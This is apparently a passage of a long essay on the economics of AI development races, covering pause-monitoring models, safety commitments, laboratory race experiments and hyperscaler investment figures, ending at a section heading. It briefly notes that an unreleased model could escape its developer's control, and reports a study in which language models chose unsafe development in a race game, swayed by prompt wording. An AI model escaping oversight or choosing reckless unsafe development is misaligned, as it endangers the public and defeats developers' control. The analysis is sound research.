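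The limits in the table are probably too generous for AI. An unreleased model can still escape its developer's control and can help build its successor, which makes a secret lead grow. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, track their internal research.

The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months to close the same gap in ability, because computing power would have kept growing. The leader would then have less time to react and would have to watch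 more closely, until monitoring cost more than the pause was worth.

In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are illustrative, but the mechanism should also apply to companies if they keep buying chips during a pause. This is a reason to doubt that a pause will last into its third year just because it held in the first.

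### Why similar models predict ruin

Fudenberg and Koh's results are consistent with the suicide region, where a worse disaster deters nobody, because the players in the two models expect different behavior from their rivals. Tan's players assume the rival will race, so they compare the two numbers under "Rival races" in the earlier table, 3.3 and 6.7, and race too. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know that slowing down can keep the rival slow and that speeding up will make it speed up too, so they compare 10 with 6.7. A higher hazard rate widens that difference and favors restraint.

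Tan's assumption fits a race that a final, hidden step could decide, since the loser would have no chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a long series of releases in which each lab watches the others, which is closer to how AI development has looked so far. If AI began to improve itself quickly, development could become more like Tan's race, and the threat that sustains pacing would no longer deter labs when the danger was greatest.

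*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, they are in the "Trust" world, where both want to pause together but each fears pausing alone. If they consider it less bad, they are in "Preemption", where racing is the only stable outcome. Preemption is most common when the two states are nearly level, because a short sprint could then change who wins. The leading AI labs are close, so this result is discouraging.

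### Promises backed by penalties

Rivals who don't trust each other can promise to be careful and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, first worked out when teams in a race need such commitments. Each team either follows safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes a team *s* times as fast but gives it a probability *p* of losing everything. Teams tend to copy whichever approach is earning more, rather than calculate an equilibrium.

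In a short race for a big prize, two careless teams finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones, but each has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Teams therefore earn more on average if all are careful when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team that avoids a disaster takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carefulness spreads by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, teams become careless even though they would earn more if all were careful. This range widens with more than two teams, because one careless team is enough to win the race.

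Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should not enforce precautions when the chance of disaster is below 33%, because careless teams then earn more on average. This holds only for the industry, since the calculation includes the teams' earnings but not harm to bystanders. A one-in-three chance of a disaster that also hit the public would be far too high for society.

A regulator also rarely knows the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of penalizing carelessness without that knowledge. Under the first, teams slow down any careless rival but lose some speed themselves. Under the second, two teams can promise each other to be careful, and only a team that breaks its promise faces a penalty.

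When penalties slowed the offender a lot and the team imposing them only a little, punishing everyone made teams careful even in much of the range below 33%. Voluntary promises avoided this, because teams that wanted to take risks could openly decline to make them. When penalties slowed both teams equally, punishing everyone left many careless teams between 33% and 78%, and promises reduced their number. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

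Promises work in this model for much the same reason that the threat to race works in Fudenberg and Koh's. The teams that do well are careful if a rival promises to be and careless if it refuses, so a team gains no head start by refusing. The penalty is still necessary, because when it was inefficient, some teams promised to be careful and then cheated.

However, the teams meet in pairs, so two of them can agree between themselves to slow down. A third lab that made no promise could overtake both, and in Gan's model of three labs, a voluntary pledge to limit speed achieves little unless it binds all three.

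## What people and AI models do in laboratory races

Most of these models assume that firms work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists test such assumptions by paying people to compete in laboratory races. Because the experimenter sets the prize and the rules, they can calculate exactly what the theory predicts and compare it with what the subjects choose.

### Spending more than the prize

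In a typical contest experiment, each subject receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on a chance of winning a prize. Subjects usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, and in the median experiment as of 2013 they spent 72% more. At that rate, two people competing for a prize of 400 would together spend 344 instead of 200. Four people would spend 516 instead of 300, which is more than the prize is worth.

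How much people overspend depends on the contest's rules. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments*, covered Tullock's lottery, the all-pay auction and the rank-order tournament, in which the highest output wins and output depends on both effort and luck. Overspending is generally lowest in tournaments, where Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) had found average effort close to the predicted level. In all-pay auctions, groups of three or more tend to overspend, but pairs don't always.

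In *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reanalysed data from 30 Tullock contests and found that the percentage of overspending rises with the number of contestants. It also rises and then falls as the relative size of subjects' budgets increases. People overspend less when they don't know how many rivals they have and might turn out to be alone, but no frontier AI developer could believe it might be alone.

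Some of the extra spending may come from the joy of winning. Equilibrium spending in Tullock's contest is proportional to the prize, so this motive alone could explain 72% overspending only if subjects valued winning itself at 72% of the prize. Experimenters measure the motive by running contests with no prize, where any money subjects spend must be for the pleasure of winning. That pleasure could plausibly be worth as much as a prize of a few dollars, but it would add very little to a prize of hundreds of billions.

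Concern for relative standing is harder to dismiss, because it grows with the prize and so would not disappear at higher stakes. If two people compete and each dislikes the other gaining a dollar as much as losing 72 cents of their own, they also behave as if the prize were 72% larger. Executives who care about beating a particular competitor may have the same motive.

Subjects also make mistakes, and a mistake costs little if nobody else makes it. In the earlier example of four firms and a prize of 400, each firm should spend 75 and can expect a profit of 25. A firm that spent 129 while the others spent 75 would still expect about 17. But if all four spent 129, each would expect to lose 29. Mistakes tend to push average spending up, because subjects can't spend less than zero but may have budgets far above 75.

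These averages hide large differences between subjects who face the same prizes and odds. Those differences matter because the biggest spender in the AI industry may set the pace for everyone else.

### Investing too early

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, had 72 students decide when to make an investment. Its value started at 50 and tended to grow, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80. For 25 rounds they competed in groups of three, in which the first to invest earned the value minus their cost and the others earned nothing. In the other 20 rounds, each student had an investment to themselves.

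The median student without rivals invested at a value of about 80, or about 87 in a version of the game that rewarded waiting more. With two rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions. This fits the real-option models, in which the threat of preemption removes much of the reason to wait.

Theory was more accurate for students who raced than for those who invested alone. It predicted that a lone investor would wait until the investment was worth 1.5 times its cost, or 1.8 times in the version that rewarded patience. Most lone students invested well before that, so people can invest too early even without a rival.

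The racing students became less patient with practice. They began by waiting until the value was 7 or 8 above their cost, close to the best simple rule, but cut that margin by 0.1 to 0.2 each round and ended up investing too early even by their own benchmark. Their average earnings still came close to the equilibrium prediction, and the student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the races.

In theory, a contestant who moves first can spend heavily to discourage the others. But in experiments with three players who spent in turn, later players answered high spending with high spending of their own, and first movers learned to hold back. Total spending fell when players could see more of what others had already spent, although in theory it should have risen. An AI developer that builds early to scare off its rivals may therefore provoke them into building heavily too.

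### Leads that don't settle the race

Daniel Zizzo's 2002 experiment tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage patent race, in which the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders in the experiment invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, but so did players in general, so Zizzo found only limited support for the theory.

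Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory with a race that involved no luck. In eight sessions of ten races each, pairs of subjects chose between no research, a little and a lot. If both did research, each learned something from the other's work. Tied players invested the most and followers the least. Players also wasted more money in races that began level than in races where one player started ahead.

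But players also wasted money in the unequal races, where theory predicts no waste because the follower should give up. Some kept racing anyway. Together with Zizzo's result, this suggests that a lead is less valuable than theory implies, since a leader can't count on its rival to quit.

Cooperation between equals can also be fragile. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finishing line. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no finishing line, which helps explain why restraint can last in it. Silipo's result would be more relevant if AI developers came to believe that a decisive breakthrough was close.

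### A race between safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a game that, unlike these experiments, lets players gain speed by taking less care. Two players each represent a company in a technological race, and in every round they choose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5.

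Unsafe development also earns more immediately. Each company earns 1 unit if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

After the race ends, the winner, or either company in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that loses the race faces no such risk. The table shows the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

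| The player's choice in every round | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% or 90%, a player whose rival always makes the same choice does best by matching it, and both earn the most when both are safe. But a lead of half a step is enough to win. Even at 90%, a player who chose unsafe development just once in a nine-round race against an always-safe rival would expect to earn 99.

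Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction, players were no safer at 90% than at 60%. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their choices in the game.

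The higher rate at 10% is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, sex, age and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Players seemed to respond more to each other. After a player chose safe development, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 90% higher if their rival had just chosen unsafe development rather than safe. Part of this increase may exist only because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a second analysis that accounted for these differences, the increase was about 33% and narrowly missed statistical significance.

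The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. That estimate is barely significant, and another version of the analysis gives a smaller estimate that is not significant. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory because they looked for them only after their registered predictions had failed.

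Unsafe choices also put a player ahead, so the leaders include many habitual risk-takers. This could hide a real tendency for players who are behind to take risks. Experimenters could avoid this problem by randomly choosing who starts behind.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same game and compared them with 340 of the human players. Most of the seven were small, cheap versions of their makers' models.

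| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average but played differently. Pham and colleagues grouped players by their moves and positions in each round and found eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven and Claude Opus 5 followed only two, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them.

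The models also differed in how they responded to risk. After the first round, Claude Opus 5 almost always made the unsafe choice at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. GPT-5-nano made it 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level. In Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, where players tend to copy whatever strategy earns more, 99% of choices are unsafe at 10% risk and 2% at 90%. Claude Opus 5's choices were much closer to those predictions than people's were.

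Pham and colleagues used a single sentence to describe the company's executive to the model, at one of six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The low rates in the table are poor evidence that a model is cautious by nature. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of their instructions could matter more than the choice of model.

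A model may also play the game without correctly working out its state or payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model, and it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but this test did not cover the seven in the table.

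The number of rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models acted unsafely. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures don't show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

### From a £2 prize to an AI company

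The laboratory results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Competition makes people invest earlier, and evenly matched races waste more than unequal ones. Both findings fit the theory and don't depend on exactly how much participants were paid. The 72% figure could be very different for a company, which has months to decide, a finance department to check its calculations and shareholders who can object.

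Careful calculation would remove mistakes, but four firms that made none would still spend a combined three quarters of the prize's value in Tullock's contest. Experience has mixed effects. Kassab and Xie's subjects moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of their sessions, while the students in the preemption experiment became hastier with practice.

A more specific weakness of the AI-race game is that only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback. A player who stays safe against a reckless rival loses the race but keeps its earnings. A catastrophe that hit every developer would take those earnings too. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, a safe player facing an always-unsafe rival at a maximum risk of 90% would expect about 0.5 units instead of 5.4, and would have less reason to hold back.

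If a setback were shared, an unsafe choice could also ruin somebody else, so some people might refuse to make it. Neither 2026 experiment tests which of these effects is stronger. The 56% rate of unsafe choices could therefore overstate or understate the rate in a race where one company's accident would harm everyone.

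## What accounts and calibrated models show about AI overspending

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what the prize in AI is worth. Company accounts can show how much the racing firms spend and how they pay for it, but economists need a model to judge whether the total is too high. Two models appeared in the summer of 2026. One, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, treats the build-out as a race that has pushed investment about 50% too high. The other treats much the same spending as a sign that AI has made capital far more productive.

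### A trillion dollars a year

The four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table compares the companies' October forecasts for 2026 with figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since no company had issued a formal forecast for that year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

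| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Total | 219 | 360 | 720–740 | 985 |

Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover fiscal years that ended in June. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

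Wachter and Wachter put the spending of these four companies and Oracle at 2.4% of US output in 2026, up from 0.6% in 2022. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough, because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

The four hyperscalers used to easily cover this spending with cash from their operations. Their combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The later figure implies that capital expenditure took roughly 90% of the cash from their operations. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 20% more on capital investment than its operations brought in, though a European fine and a stock of chips for sale made that quarter look worse than usual.

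Borrowing covers part of the gap. Bank of America counted $121 billion of US bonds issued by the four hyperscalers and Oracle in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Oracle followed in February 2026 with a $50 billion financing program to fund the next year's construction. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* noted that by the middle of the year lenders had begun to charge some AI firms slightly more for default risk, while stock investors were still pricing in large gains.

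Capital expenditure also understates what the companies have promised to pay. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun. Meta is paying for only 20% of two data center projects expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. BIS argues that shortages of chips and power encourage such promises, because firms that fear missing out sign longer contracts. These commitments fit the preemption models well, but a firm with no rivals would also sign early if it expected a shortage.

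### Who keeps the money

A dollar that a customer spends on AI may pass from a lab to a cloud company and then to a chip maker. Chip makers have made most of the profit so far. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, made a net profit of $31.9 billion on sales of $57.0 billion. The chips and systems it sold cost about 27 cents per dollar of sales to supply.

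Cloud companies also report good profits. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made $11.4 billion before interest and tax on sales of $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025. But these profits depend on how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so $60 billion of servers lowers its profit by $10 billion a year. If they became obsolete after four years, the true cost would be $15 billion a year, and Alphabet would have overstated its profit by $5 billion a year.

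The labs have mostly lost money. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had taken in about $4.3 billion in the first half of the year and had an operating loss of $7.8 billion. These figures show how much a lab depends on investors, though they are old for a business growing this quickly, and by Amodei's account a lab can lose money while every one of its models is profitable. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly distinguishes chip makers, which may already be collecting cash, from labs, whose valuations may rest on optimistic assumptions about future margins.

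Users may be benefiting most. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (small pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. Competition forces labs that cut their costs this fast to pass on most of the savings, much of which they would keep if they had no rivals. Some products are still priced below cost. Meta says that Muse, its AI agent, needs a great deal of computing, but it expects to make the agent more than ten times as efficient within a year, which should make it profitable once revenue grows.

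Because of these transfers, the amount wasted depends on whether the benchmark is the firms' cost or society's. When the racing firms spent $100 on Nvidia's chips, the whole $100 was a cost to them. For society, about $56 of it was a transfer to Nvidia as profit, and at most $44 went on designing and making the chips. So if half of the chips turned out to be useless, the firms would have wasted $50 and society about $22, provided the chips had no better use elsewhere.

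### Suppliers that finance their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centers with millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia", according to *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a study by the Indian think tank Takshashila. The study also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such deals could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's sales.

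Such deals, which economists call circular financing, can keep a lab in the race after outside investors have lost faith in it. Suppose a lab wants $100 of chips and has no money. Its supplier buys $100 of the lab's shares, and the lab spends the $100 on chips that cost the supplier $27 to make. The supplier has in effect paid $27 for the shares, so it gains if they are worth more than that. An outside investor would have to believe they were worth $100.

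This reasoning holds only if the supplier has chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $100 in cash for the same chips, taking shares instead costs the supplier $100, and it has no more reason to overpay for them than anyone else. Circular deals are therefore more worrying if suppliers keep making such deals after a shortage ends than while chips are scarce.

Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, tried to measure how common these arrangements are. They started with 1,246 AI firms and matched investment deals between 2021 and 2025 with records of who supplies whom. By value, 55% of the investment that AI firms received came from other AI firms. Of the money in deals between AI firms, 46% was in deals where an investor and the recipient also did business with each other. Together these figures suggest that about a quarter of the investment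 in AI firms was circular in this sense. In most of the circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

That estimate of a quarter is probably too high. Frost and colleagues count the whole value of a funding round as circular if just one of the AI firms investing in it trades with the recipient, even if the trade happened years before or after the investment. They also give an innocent explanation for many of the deals, which is that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products, so it knows more about the customer's prospects than a bank does.

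The press has reported much larger totals. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the underlying deals by how binding they are, and finds that the headline sums of $800 billion or more combine signed contracts with letters of intent, such as Nvidia's $100 billion promise to OpenAI.

### The BIS model of the race

*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper published in July 2026, models firms competing for a few dominant positions in the AI market. As in Tullock's contest, each firm in the model ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals, so together they invest more than the technology's return to society justifies.

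In the model, which uses numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in what the paper calls a conservative baseline. It is about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy only a little more when the price falls. Hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If these ratios applied to all of that spending, about $240 billion would be excess in the baseline case and about $490 billion in the case with less elastic demand.

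In the model, firms commit early because a head start improves their chances, so they make their largest decisions before they know how much AI will earn. This makes a bust more likely, and the bust is deeper if the boom was larger. The boom can continue only if productivity improves strongly.

Debt adds to the damage because AI hardware is specialized. Suppose a company has to sell a data center that cost 100. In normal times a competitor might pay 60, but in a bust competitors are short of money too, and the price may drop to 30. A lender owed 20 gets everything back in both cases, but a lender owed 50 loses 20 in the bust. As more companies sell, the price falls further and other lenders also lose money. Circular financing also spreads losses, since a supplier that owns part of a failed lab loses both an investment and a customer. In the paper's analysis of these links, one failure can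 bring down other firms, especially when a few companies hold most of the connections.

A month earlier, BIS's annual report had used a contest model with debt and cross-firm financing to compare two scenarios. In "AI delivers", the firms earn their full expected revenue. In "AI disappoints", AI turns out half as productive and some of the financing falls away. The sector's surplus, measured as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt payments, shrinks as competition drives spending up and can turn negative if AI disappoints.

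BIS plotted these scenarios for total spending of $2.0 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. That range may be too low. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the hyperscalers and Oracle will have spent $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027. If they then kept spending at the 2027 rate, the total would reach $5.5 trillion by the end of 2030, although some of that would pay for things other than AI.

### What drives the estimate

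The jump from 1.5 to three shows how much the result depends on demand, which is one of the hardest things to know about a new product. A simple example, separate from the BIS model, illustrates why demand matters so much. Four equal firms rent out identical computing capacity and compete by choosing how much to build. The table compares what they build with the amount that would maximize their combined profit and with the amount that would be best for society, including customers.

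| Extra demand from a 1% price cut | Capacity relative to the industry's best | Capacity relative to society's best |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 times | 0.77 times |
| 2% | 3.1 times | 0.77 times |
| 1.2% | 6.5 times | 0.76 times |

When demand is less elastic, each new data center mostly lowers the price all four firms get, so they overbuild more by the industry's benchmark. But in every row they build about a quarter less than would be best for society, because customers would gain more from lower prices than the firms would lose.

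Firms overinvest by society's benchmark only if some of their spending does little except move customers from one firm to another. Training runs are the most likely example. If four labs each spend $10 billion to train models that do the same things, customers get better service and lower prices than they would from one lab, but probably not four times the benefit. A data center that serves customers who would otherwise go without is a much weaker example.

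The BIS working paper's ratio of 1.5 is for society as a whole, so it depends on how much spending is of each kind and how much customers gain. Company accounts and deal announcements contain neither number. I trust the paper's account of the mechanism more than its ratio. The ratio could be too high if users keep most of the benefit, as the fall in prices suggests. It could also be too low, because harm from AI systems released in a hurry would not appear in company accounts until someone had to pay for it.

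The estimate also depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can always catch up within months, a dominant position is worth less than assumed in the model.

BIS supports its warning with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom. Each began with a real technological advance and ended with a collapse in investment. These examples show that investors can lose money even when the technology is valuable, but they don't show how often booms end this way, because BIS chose famous booms that did.

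### The same spending as a sign of confidence

Jessica and Jonathan Wachter assume the opposite, that the companies are not destroying value overall. They ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for the spending to break even.

In their model, the best amount of capital to own rises in proportion to productivity. The hyperscalers and Oracle spent $155 billion in 2022, which the model treats as just enough to replace equipment that wore out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they must have owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend an estimated $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity rises by a factor *g*. The firms then need to own 620*g*, and they also have to replace a quarter of their equipment every year. Solving for *g* gives

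*g* = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7.

AI capital must therefore have become about 2.7 times as productive, or the firms must believe it has. The return that investors demand doesn't affect this number, because it lowers the best amount of capital before and after the jump by the same proportion. But the number depends on how long the equipment lasts, and falls to 2.3 if the assumed lifetime is raised from four years to the six that Alphabet uses for servers.

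Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. Depending on how many jumps occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total US growth by 2030. Even the lowest figure is far above economists' estimates based on the tasks AI can do, such as Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7-point rise in productivity over ten years. The companies may know something the economists don't, or they may be spending for a reason the model leaves out.

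The paper gives two such reasons. Managers may be too optimistic, which would make the boom a bubble in the sense used earlier. Or each company may be investing as if it will win an outsized share of the market, as in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's patent races. To address the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump is still large, ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

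This answer is weak because a company that expects to take customers from its rivals will want more data centers even if AI has become no more productive. The formula will count that extra demand as a rise in productivity. Oracle, for example, spent only $5 billion in 2022 and has since signed a reported $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing. Its figure of 6.1 seems to reflect a small cloud company's effort to become a big one more than a sixfold rise in the productivity of its machines.

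We can combine the two papers' results by treating part of the $2,452 billion as excess and calculating the productivity gain that would justify the rest. The calculation assumes that spending before the boom was efficient.

| Spending relative to the efficient level | Productivity gain that justifies the efficient part |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 times | 1.2 times |
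| 4 times | None |

Every row fits the observed spending exactly. That spending is consistent with no overspending if AI capital has become 2.7 times as productive, and with three quarters of the money being wasted if productivity hasn't risen at all. The total can't show which is true, however large it gets. BIS's conservative baseline still allows for capital to have become almost twice as productive, so the two papers conflict less than they first seem to.

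### Evidence that could separate a race from a large prize

The executives' favorite evidence is that they can't build fast enough to meet demand. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reports that in October 2026 customers were queuing for cloud capacity and the big cloud companies had orders running into 2028. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said he believed AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He agreed that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in".

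Full data centers are good evidence that companies haven't already built more than customers want, but weaker evidence about future demand. Some of the orders come from labs that pay with money raised from their own suppliers, and some of the use comes from products like Muse that don't yet cover their costs. If investors stopped funding the labs, some of those orders would disappear. Investors seem unsure. Amazon's shares fell after its October results because its AI spending overshadowed its cloud unit's growth (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

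Both explanations predict a shortage, because firms would order everything their suppliers could deliver whether they were racing or had a very profitable market in front of them. How a company responds to its rivals would be better evidence. If Meta announces a larger budget and Alphabet then raises its own, with no news about demand to explain it, Alphabet is probably racing. If both raise their budgets after a month of strong sales, they may only be responding to the same demand. The spending of all the companies in the first table rose together, which is consistent with either explanation.

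Rental prices for computing capacity would help too. If rents stay high as new data centers open, the firms are filling a real gap, and even a firm with no rivals would have wanted much of the capacity. If rents fall sharply while the firms keep building, each must be counting on taking customers from the others or on demand that has yet to appear.

It would be just as useful to know how much computing goes to training and how much to paying customers, since labs are most likely to duplicate each other's work in training. The terms of the big contracts also matter, because a firm that can cancel has committed to much less than the headline amount. BIS says that companies disclose these terms poorly and that data center leases often contain exit clauses.

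### Drugs, chemicals and fiber

Economists have had such detailed data in a few older industries. *Racing to Invest?* (1994), by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, used internal records from ten large drug companies, broken down by research program. After allowing for scientific opportunities that all the companies could see, it found that one company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals', even though drug research looks like an ideal patent race, since the first company to patent a molecule can keep others from selling it. Companies mostly followed their own expertise and changed course slowly. They also tended to have more success in fields where their rivals were succeeding, which suggests that they learned from each other's research and were not just competing for a fixed stock of discoveries.

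This result suggests that firms increasing their spending at the same time are not always racing, but it may not carry over to AI. A drug company could choose among many diseases and had reason to pick one its rivals had neglected. The leading AI developers build similar general-purpose models for overlapping customers, and their executives openly cite the danger of falling behind.

In a 1987 study of 38 chemical products, Marvin Lieberman tested Spence and Dixit's idea that companies build spare capacity to scare off newcomers, and found that they rarely did. Established producers and newcomers both carried spare capacity, mainly because demand fluctuated and chemical plants come only in large sizes. One exception was DuPont, which in the 1970s expanded its production of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, ahead of demand to exploit a cheaper process that its competitors lacked. The US Federal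 Trade Commission dismissed an antitrust case over the expansion in 1980. DuPont had a large cost advantage, which no AI developer clearly has. If AI data centers stand half empty in 2029, Lieberman's findings suggest considering disappointing demand and the size of each project before concluding that the owners built them to deter rivals.

The fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s is the closest parallel to the AI build-out in scale, and the one that ended worst for investors. Telecommunications companies raced to build national networks, often along the same routes. Some executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would have meant a roughly 2,000-fold increase in three years. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling roughly once a year, or about eightfold in three years. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send many more signals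 through each fiber. Most of the new fiber lay unused when the boom ended, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

The fiber companies were in both a race and a bubble. They duplicated each other's networks and misjudged the prize. AI differs on the second point, since its machines are busy today, while the fiber sat unused from the start. But AI is more exposed to rapid technical progress, which also hurt the fiber companies. If Muse becomes ten times as efficient in a year, Meta will need ten times as much use to keep the same machines busy. Cheaper AI has so far brought in enough new use to fill the data centers, but that has to keep happening every year.

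Fiber also kept its value to society in a way that chips will not. When demand caught up in the following decade, internet companies could use the fiber for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. If AI equipment wears out at the rate Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a quarter of it would be left after a five-year glut. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but they account for less of the spending, about 35% of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

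## What real races have done to quality and safety

The fiber companies laid too much fiber, but the fiber worked. A race can also make the product worse, because a team that fears losing has a reason to stop checking its work early. This is partly why models of an AI race predict that teams will do too little on safety. Real competitors are easiest to study in biology, where thousands of small races have left a public record of the quality of each team's work.

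### Rushed proteins

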